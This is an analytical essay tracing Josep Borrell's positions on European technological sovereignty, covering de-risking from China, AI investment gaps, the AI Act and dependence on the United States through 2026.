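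In *We must learn to live with China*, a June 2023 interview in geopolitique.eu, Borrell said there was "no magic bullet" for reducing Europe's dependencies. His proposed measures were more varied suppliers, controls on incoming and possibly outgoing investment, a law against economic coercion, and closer ties with India, Japan and South Korea. He also doubted that Europe could "feel completely at ease" in a world of two disconnected technological ecosystems, because it relied so heavily on world markets. Listed European companies earned 8% of their revenue in China, twice the American share. This helps explain why he resisted decoupling, though companies with large sales in China also have more to lose from Chinese pressure.

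In a speech at Peking University in October, Borrell (2023, *China*) defined de-risking as an attempt to spread the risks of "excessive dependence on one market". He said that China supplied between 93% and 97% of the magnesium, lithium and rare earths used in Europe, and that Europe needed them for its green transition. The pandemic and the Russian invasion of Ukraine had already forced Europe to find other suppliers quickly and at high cost.

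Borrell told the students that China had pursued "self-reliance" for years without calling it de-risking. He quoted Xi Jinping's 2020 statement that China must build a domestic supply system that was "independently controllable, secure and reliable", and called this "de-risking with Chinese characteristics".

The line suited that audience, because governments find it awkward to condemn abroad what they practise at home. But the two policies are not quite the same, as Borrell admitted two months later in EEAS's *EU-China Summit*, a blog post on the leaders' meeting in Beijing. Xi wanted supply chains that China could control by itself, whereas the EU only wanted more suppliers. The European policy is therefore milder, but it leaves Europe exposed wherever no second supplier exists at a useful scale, as with rare earths.

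At the summit, Chinese leaders objected to the term "systemic rival" and tended to see de-risking as decoupling by another name. Borrell answered that de-risking was "not an anti-Chinese move" but common sense, and recalled that during the pandemic Europe had found it did not produce "even a gram of paracetamol". The EU's trade deficit with China had more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, to nearly €400 billion. Borrell blamed subsidies and closed markets, while the Chinese credited their companies' innovation and complained that Europe would not sell them its advanced technology.

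Borrell's claim at Peking University that such precautions "are not taken for political reasons" is hard to accept. He had argued since 2019 that trade and technology were political weapons, and the Dutch had just restricted ASML's exports on security grounds. Three days after the Dutch published their order, China announced controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In 2025 it restricted rare earths in a dispute with Washington that also affected European companies, as Reiners recounts. Borrell had correctly identified Europe's weakness, but it remained after two years of de-risking.

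### Four technologies and a forecast about batteries

On 3 October 2023, ten days before Borrell's speech, the Commission listed ten critical technologies and picked four for a first risk assessment: advanced semiconductors, artificial intelligence, quantum computing and biotechnology. The list partly filled the gap in the 2020 essay by being more precise about which technologies mattered.

The assessment did not name China as its target. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, considered this wise in *EU risk assessment + Borrell and Wang dialogue*. Member states carry out most economic security policy, and some would have resisted an openly anti-Chinese exercise. A neutral tool can also be used against other countries. Brussels had designed its anti-coercion law with the first Trump administration in mind, then turned its attention to China. But an assessment obliges nobody to act,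 and governments that disagreed about China could still disagree about how to respond to the results.

Borrell had made one of his most specific predictions about batteries, which were not among the four. In 2020 he forecast that by 2025 Europe could make enough battery cells for its own car industry. In 2025, however, European carmakers were still importing large numbers of cells from China. In March of that year Northvolt, the Swedish company that had raised more money than any other European cell maker, filed for bankruptcy.

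Large factories opened in Poland and Hungary, bringing Europe closer to the target on paper, but South Korean companies own the biggest of them. Their output protects carmakers if China cuts off supplies, but it gives Europe little control over the technology. By December 2023 Borrell was listing batteries among the sectors where China had built up "massive overcapacities". Cheap Chinese cells lower carmakers' costs but make new European plants harder to finance, and the 2020 forecast did not allow enough for that.

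### Can Europe set rules for technology it does not lead?

Borrell's fullest statement on digital policy is *Our stakes in digital diplomacy*, an EEAS blog post from the summer of 2023. He wrote it after the foreign ministers discussed AI and digital diplomacy on 26 June. He argued that who leads in digital technology and who sets its rules was a geopolitical question, and that "to be a rule setter, Europe must indeed be a tech leader".

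Borrell began with the internet, which companies, engineers, civil society and governments have so far run together. He warned that some states wanted to decide alone what happens online. Just before the invasion of Ukraine, Russia and China had jointly claimed a "sovereign right to regulate national segments of the Internet". He feared a "splinternet" divided between an open model and strong state control. Europe and the United States are on the same side of this dispute, so here "my way" meant something close to the American way.

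On AI, he noted that "authoritative voices from inside the tech industry" were warning of "existential risks" and of people being "harmed or killed". He did not say whether he agreed, or how European law would deal with such dangers. He wrote that people had until recently dismissed the idea of rules like the AI Act as bureaucrats killing innovation, but that many were now awaiting the Act, "also in Silicon Valley". The Act, an EU law then under negotiation, sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few and places duties on others.

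That was too optimistic. In the same week as the ministers' meeting, executives from more than 150 European companies, including Siemens and Renault, signed an open letter warning that the draft AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Arguments over the Act continued after it entered into force in August 2024.

Borrell answered the common objection that Europe regulates what others build by arguing that it had more technology than people realised. He said it was "fashionable" to claim that European rules were doomed because the EU lacked the industrial firepower of China or the United States. He cited ASML, the software company SAP and the electrical equipment maker Schneider, as well as European undersea cables and 5G equipment. He also pointed out that Lumi in Finland and Leonardo in Bologna were two of the world's five fastest supercomputers.

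The supercomputers are a weaker example than they look. The EU and its member states paid for them jointly and European researchers use them, which is an achievement. But the American company HPE built Lumi with AMD processors, and the French company Atos built Leonardo with chips from Nvidia and Intel. An American export ban would have stopped either project. ChatGPT, the AI system Borrell used to illustrate his point, was also American.

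Europe did not need to lead in technology to set rules for it, which weakens both the objection and Borrell's own premise. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. A company that wants to sell to some 450 million Europeans has to follow EU law, and often finds it cheaper to make one version of its product for everyone. Legislators elsewhere then copy the rule. The size of the European market was enough for the EU's data protection law of 2016 to work this way on American platforms that had no serious European rivals.

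Europe's market gives it a say in how a company behaves there, but does not guarantee that the company will keep supplying Europe, or that Europe could replace the product if the company left. Europe needs its own technology for that, and Borrell was right to say that it could not "simply rely on regulation". He wrote that the EU was also "pushing the investment we need", but he gave no sum for AI or chips, and later came to see how large the investment gap was.

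### The Trade and Technology Council

The EU also tried to agree on rules with the United States directly. In June 2021 the two sides created the Trade and Technology Council, a forum of ministers and commissioners with ten working groups on subjects including technical standards, supply chains, data and platforms, investment screening and export controls. The council was meant to help Washington and Brussels settle their differences early and face China with compatible policies. Margrethe Vestager and the trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, led the European side, rather than Borrell.

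The EU-US Trade and Technology Council was most useful against Russia. The officials in its export control group already knew each other when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the EU and the United States imposed closely matching restrictions within days. The council also produced a joint plan for measuring the risks of AI systems, a shared list of AI terms, and arrangements for the two sides to warn each other of chip shortages and exchange information on chip subsidies.

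These are modest results for six ministerial meetings. The council could not bind either side, and it did not settle the dispute over American subsidies for electric cars built in North America. It also failed to coordinate export controls on China, the task that mattered most to ASML. The United States consulted its allies before October 2022 but then imposed controls alone, a year after the council's export control group had started work. It reached its chip deal with the Netherlands and Japan in separate talks. The council last met at ministerial level in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024 and became inactive after Trump returned to office.

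## 2024 to 2026: AI investment and dependence on the United States

Borrell travelled to California in May 2024, a month after the last ministerial meeting of the Trade and Technology Council and six months before he left office. AI was now central to his argument about dependence, though his 2020 essay had not mentioned it.

### California

Borrell met Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs the most advanced AI chips. In *Three lessons from California*, his EEAS blog post about the trip, he relays Huang's message that every country should invest in AI because "no one can afford to outsource this technology". Huang had an interest in saying so, since governments that build their own AI usually buy Nvidia's chips. Following Huang's advice would make Europe less dependent on American AI models but more dependent on American hardware. Borrell instead stressed that Nvidia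 also depended on Europe, because nobody could make its best chips without ASML's machines.

After the meeting he gave Foreign Policy an interview at Nvidia's headquarters, published as *'We Are Allied, but We Are Not Aligned'* (2024). He repeated that Europe was not equidistant and "will always be closer to Washington than to Beijing", because it shared America's economic and political model. But he complained that the United States made decisions that hurt Europe without consulting it. He cited the Inflation Reduction Act's subsidies for green industry and the 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars that the Biden administration announced that week.

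In *United States*, a speech at Stanford University, Borrell (2024) warned that Europe could become "the adjustment variable of the Chinese economy". China produces more than its own consumers buy and exports the surplus, so if America closes its market, more of that surplus goes to Europe. Electric cars were a weak example, because Americans bought hardly any Chinese ones even before the tariff. But the general forecast has held up well. In 2025, after Donald Trump raised tariffs much further, China's exports to the United States fell by about a fifth and its exports to the EU rose by about 8%.

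American officials answered Borrell's complaints about subsidies by saying that Europe should subsidise its companies too. He told the Stanford audience that it could not, because it had no federal treasury to pay for the subsidies. If each government subsidised its own companies instead, the richer countries would outbid the poorer ones and break up the single market.

### The money

Borrell's post cites private AI investment figures for 2023 from the AI Index, a yearly Stanford report. Investors put €62.5 billion into AI in the United States, around €9 billion in the EU and Britain together, and €7.3 billion in China. The American figure is about seven times the European one, although the American economy was only about a quarter larger than the EU and British economies combined.

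The Chinese figure is harder to interpret. Europe attracted more private money than China that year, yet Chinese companies have since built better models than European ones. The index counts what investors put into AI companies but leaves out much state funding and what large companies spend from their own profits. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model alarmed American investors in January 2025. A month later Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

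The American lead has grown since. Later editions of the index put private investment in the United States at about $109 billion in 2024 and $286 billion in 2025, against $9 billion and $12 billion in China. Europe's largest deals are small by comparison. In September 2025 Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known developer of AI models, raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML. Anthropic, one of its American competitors, raised $13 billion that month.

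Borrell found a similar gap in defence. In *Defence technologies*, an EEAS post from autumn 2024, he wrote that the EU and its member states spent €14.4 billion a year on military research and development, while the United States spent €130 billion. He called this ten times more, though nine is closer. European governments also each set their own research priorities and bought only 18% of their equipment jointly. The European Defence Fund, which was meant to encourage common projects, had €8 billion for seven years, about as much as the United States spent on military research and development in three weeks.

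The two gaps are connected, because armies increasingly use technology first developed for civilian customers. Borrell pointed out that an advanced chip costs billions to develop and that only commercial sales, from computer games to AI, can pay for it. In Ukraine, Microsoft had protected government data and Starlink had kept the army online. American companies had been very useful to a European country at war, but its defence had also depended heavily on their decisions.

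### Borrell's remedies

Borrell proposed spending public money on supercomputers and quantum technology, unifying Europe's capital markets, and issuing joint debt for defence. The EU has taken steps towards all three, with mixed results.

Europe has made the most progress in computing. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres, and that September Germany opened Jupiter, Europe's most powerful supercomputer. European researchers gained computing capacity they badly needed, but Jupiter, like Leonardo before it, runs on Nvidia chips.

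Borrell adopted Enrico Letta's idea of a "Savings and Investments Union", which would channel more of Europeans' €33 trillion in private savings into European technology. Much of that money is in bank deposits and pensions that people would not want to risk on start-ups, so the amount available is smaller than the total. The Commission published a strategy under the same name in March 2025. A real union would require governments to align their insolvency, tax and pension rules more closely, which they have resisted for years.

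Joint debt was the most controversial of the three. Borrell asked whether it was fair to use common borrowing to equip countries that had neglected their own armies. He answered that if governments truly saw Russia as an existential threat, they would decide quickly. In May 2025 governments agreed that the EU would borrow up to €150 billion and lend it to member states for defence. This was a large step, but each country must repay its share, and because the loans mainly buy weapons, they do little to close the research gap.

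### Did regulation hold Europe back?

Borrell blamed Europe's lag on weak capital markets and a habit of investing in the industries of the past. He rejected the view, common in Silicon Valley, that Europe lagged because it regulated too much. He told Foreign Policy that twenty years earlier, "when the regulation was not there, we were already lagging behind".

Four months later, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that supported much of Borrell's diagnosis. Politis' *Architects of Our Own Future* recounts its findings that digital technology was the main reason American productivity had pulled ahead of Europe's, and that the two economies were broadly level without the main information and communications sectors. Draghi also found that Europe lacked venture capital and that its companies struggled to grow across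 borders. But he counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he considered the burden on young companies a serious part of the problem.

Industry critics go further. In *Europe wants more control over global AI services*, a Fortune column, Ahmed (2026) names over-regulation as one reason Europe has no Google and says few people would solve the problem with more rules. But Ahmed also blames differing national approaches to capital markets, which was Borrell's explanation.

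His argument from timing weakens the strongest version of the criticism, because the AI Act entered into force only in August 2024 and can hardly explain why Europe had missed out on search engines, smartphones and cloud computing. But he was wrong to suggest that there had been no regulation. The EU had a data protection directive from 1995, and companies also faced separate national rules on employment, tax and bankruptcy. Rules that did not create the American lead may still help to preserve it, since the cost of legal advice is a greater burden for a start-up with ten employees than for Google.

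### What Californians thought of the AI Act

Borrell also reported that the tech leaders he met had "largely welcomed" European regulation, particularly the AI Act, and that California's legislators were keen to align their laws with it. But when asked about industry pushback in an interview that week, he acknowledged "a certain feeling that over-regulation can inhibit technological development".

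He was partly right about California's legislators. They passed a strict AI safety bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, Newsom signed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. California therefore regulates advanced AI, but imposes fewer obligations than Europe does.

Washington became much more hostile after Trump returned to office. In 2025 the US Trade Representative listed parts of the EU's digital rules as barriers to American companies, according to IMD, a Swiss business school. Ahmed reports that Trump has called the EU's proposals "all designed to harm or discriminate against American technology". In December 2025 the United States banned five Europeans from entry, including Thierry Breton, Borrell's former colleague in the Commission. That dispute mostly concerned EU laws on online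 platforms, but it showed that European officials could now be barred from the United States for writing digital rules. The article *Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology* argues that Washington uses Europe's technological dependencies to press for regulatory change.

The EU then softened the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and later still for AI built into products. In May 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed on a delay. American pressure was one cause, but European companies had also lobbied for it. Other parts of the Act went ahead, including transparency duties for certain AI systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission issued guidelines on these duties in July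 (Centro de Documentación Europea de la Universidad de Almería, 2026).

Borrell has changed his assessment too. At a session for executives in 2026, he described a "regulatory see-saw" in which Brussels was dismantling laws it had passed two years before, according to Thinking Heads' *The Paradigm of European Strategic Autonomy in 2026*. In February 2026 he told the Catalan newspaper Ara that Europe was still a major regulatory power, "though less so these days". He said a regulator must be able to make others accept its rules, or at least be safe from threats when it applies them. In 2023 he had treated technological leadership as the condition for setting rules, and he now added political strength.

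### His verdict on his own term

In November 2024, shortly before leaving office, Borrell compared his 2019 programme with the results in the EEAS's *The difficult process of learning to "speak the language of power"*. He had promised to combine the member states' power with the Commission's policies, but he admitted that this goal had "only been partially achieved".

Borrell counted economic policy among the areas that had changed the most. The EU had disciplined the big online platforms, tightened the screening of foreign investment and the control of sensitive exports, and begun to assess its dependence on particular suppliers. Much of this was other commissioners' work. He recognised that the EU still had a "huge technological backlog", and cited Draghi's estimate that Europe needed to invest an extra €800 billion a year, about 5% of its output. But he worried that Europe would find the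 money by investing less in Africa, Latin America and Asia, and leave those regions to China and Russia.

Much of the post is about how the EU makes decisions. Borrell wrote that unanimity had delayed Europe by weeks or months in crisis after crisis, and suggested replacing it with a very large majority, or unanimity minus one or two states. He also believed the treaty intended the High Representative to chair the meetings of trade ministers, and complained that this no longer happened. Chairing them would have given him more say over the economic instruments he wanted to use.

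This verdict is fair and quite modest, but it leaves unclear what speaking the language of power means in practice. Borrell began his answer with "It's difficult to give an example" when Foreign Policy asked him about this in May, after more than four years in the job.

### From ally to adversary

Borrell became much harsher about the United States after leaving office. When the Trump administration published its National Security Strategy in December 2025, he accused it of wanting "a white Europe, divided into separate states" that would submit to its demands. He urged European leaders to stop denying that Trump was an adversary and to defend the EU's technological, military and political sovereignty, Prensa Latina reported.

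A few weeks later he told the Spanish broadcaster Antena 3 that many people still assumed the United States was Europe's main ally, "but it no longer is", according to torre.news' *EU must stop treating US as its main ally* (2026). His reasons included the ban on Breton. In February, in Ara's *Now, European history is being written by Putin, Trump, and Xi* (2026), he ranked Vladimir Putin as Europe's first enemy, Trump as its second and Xi Jinping "much further behind". He also said it was essential for Europe to eventually forge closer ties with China, while protecting its own industry and remembering how different China's political values were.

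Less than two years earlier, Borrell had said Europe would "always" be closer to Washington. He might answer that his principle was the same and that the US government had moved away from Europe. He told Ara that Trump's government no longer shared Europe's values, though he excluded American society from this criticism. This is consistent, but it means his rejection of equidistance between the United States and China always depended on who governed the United States, a condition he had not mentioned in 2020 or 2024.

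In *Josep Borrell*, an interview with López Plana (2026) published in March, Borrell said Europe relied on the United States for cloud computing, undersea cables, intelligence satellites, gas and weapons. "You can't win a commercial battle against the country that guarantees your military security," he said. He gave this as the reason the EU had accepted the Turnberry agreement of July 2025, under which the United States raised tariffs on European goods and Europe lowered its own. Former colleagues had told him that if Europe had refused, Washington might have disconnected the satellites that guide Ukrainian missiles.

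In 2020 Borrell had not explained how Europe could refuse a demand from its protector, and by 2026 he was describing a case in which it had not dared to. He still thought appeasement was a mistake, because Trump always asked for more, but he acknowledged that there was no quick way out. He said Europe could not do entirely without its American ally, however much it armed itself. He agreed with his successor, Kaja Kallas, that Europeans should rearm while trying to keep America's friendship.

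Some of Borrell's claims about technology were too strong. Thinking Heads reports that he said American providers held 100% of the cloud computing that matters to European companies and institutions. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have around 70% of the European market, and European providers have about 15%. Ahmed notes that the Dutch central bank recently chose a German provider, Schwarz Digits. But a hospital that runs on Microsoft's cloud cannot quickly move to another provider, so his warning does not depend on the exact share.

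He also suspected a bubble in AI and said that no rate of return could justify Nvidia's market value, which exceeded India's GDP. The comparison proves little, because market value is the price of a company and GDP is a country's annual output. But if he is right about the bubble, Europe has a reason to be careful about how much computing equipment it buys at today's prices, which complicates his 2024 advice.

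On 11 June 2026, at a business meeting in the Pyrenees, Borrell called on the EU to reduce its reliance on the United States, particularly in technology and energy. According to Brussels Signal's *Borrell warns war is 'a possible reality' in Europe*, he said Europe should develop its own capabilities rather than return to Russian supplies or draw closer to China. This is in tension with what he had told Ara in February, but he most likely wanted better political and trade relations with Beijing without making China a replacement supplier.

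### The technology sovereignty package

Eight days earlier, the Commission had presented a "technology sovereignty package" with much the same aim. Borrell had been out of office for a year and a half and had no part in proposing it. The European Commission's *La Comisión propone un paquete de soberanía tecnológica* (2026) describes measures on semiconductors, AI, cloud computing and open-source software. They include a preference for European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud and AI. The Commission estimates that non-EU companies provide more than 80% of the EU's digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

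Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, responded two days later. He had not yet studied the details but worried that Europe was trying to "decouple" from the United States. "We're in an AI war with China," he said in Dawn's *Envoy warns EU to side with US in 'AI war' with China* (2026), warning that Beijing might use a technological lead to coerce Europe. He thought Europe was too far behind to catch up alone and should partner with America.

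Puzder may well be right about catching up. His warning about coercion is less persuasive coming from Washington, because Europeans had begun to fear American coercion too. The package responded both to Chinese pressure over chips and rare earths in 2025 and to the worry that Trump might use American cloud services as a "kill switch". IMD points out that Europe has treated exposure to Chinese jurisdiction as a threat to its sovereignty and exposure to American jurisdiction as an acceptable part of the alliance. The package is an attempt to correct this inconsistency, as is Borrell's belated change of emphasis since 2020.

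Chinese state media shared the ambassador's low opinion of Europe's chances. A 2026 article in the overseas edition of People's Daily was headlined *谋求技术主权，欧盟心有余而力不足* ("Seeking technological sovereignty, the EU has the will but lacks the strength").

Companies worried about protectionism. Ana Paula Assis chairs the Europe, Middle East, Africa and Asia Pacific business of IBM, which sells cloud services in Europe. She told Ahmed about growing up in Brazil when the government restricted imports of small computers. Brazilians got expensive copies of American machines and a black market, and found in the early 1990s how far they had fallen behind. Her example is a good warning against closing a market, but the Commission proposed a preference in sensitive public contracts, which is much milder than an import ban. *Pursuing digital sovereignty could cost Europe estimated trillions over 10 years*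 (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, has a similar weakness because it estimates the cost of complete technological independence, a goal that neither Borrell nor the Commission has set.

Project Syndicate's *The Missing Ingredient for European Tech Sovereignty* calls the package a step in the right direction that will fall short unless the EU also curbs market concentration. Subsidies for a European cloud provider achieve little if customers cannot easily leave their American one. Governments also differ in their commitment. According to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The path to digital autonomy*, France is the only member state that has consistently supported its own technology champions, such as Mistral and the cloud company OVHcloud.

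### Europe's position in late 2026

The strongest publicly available AI models now come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Europe has Mistral, good researchers and ASML, but no company at the front of either group. Funcas' *Dependencia europea de la tecnología estadounidense* (2026) found in January that European businesses mostly use American models. In November, members of the European Parliament were pressing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Two days later, European leaders were in Dublin looking for a common strategy to compete in AI, according to Euronews' *La UE debate cómo impulsar su propia inteligencia artificial* (2026).

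The Chinese models give Europe an option that Borrell did not consider in his warnings about dependence. A European company can run one on its own servers, where neither Beijing nor Washington can switch it off. The company would still rely on a Chinese developer for the next version, and probably on Nvidia for chips. It would also have to check the model for censorship and security flaws.
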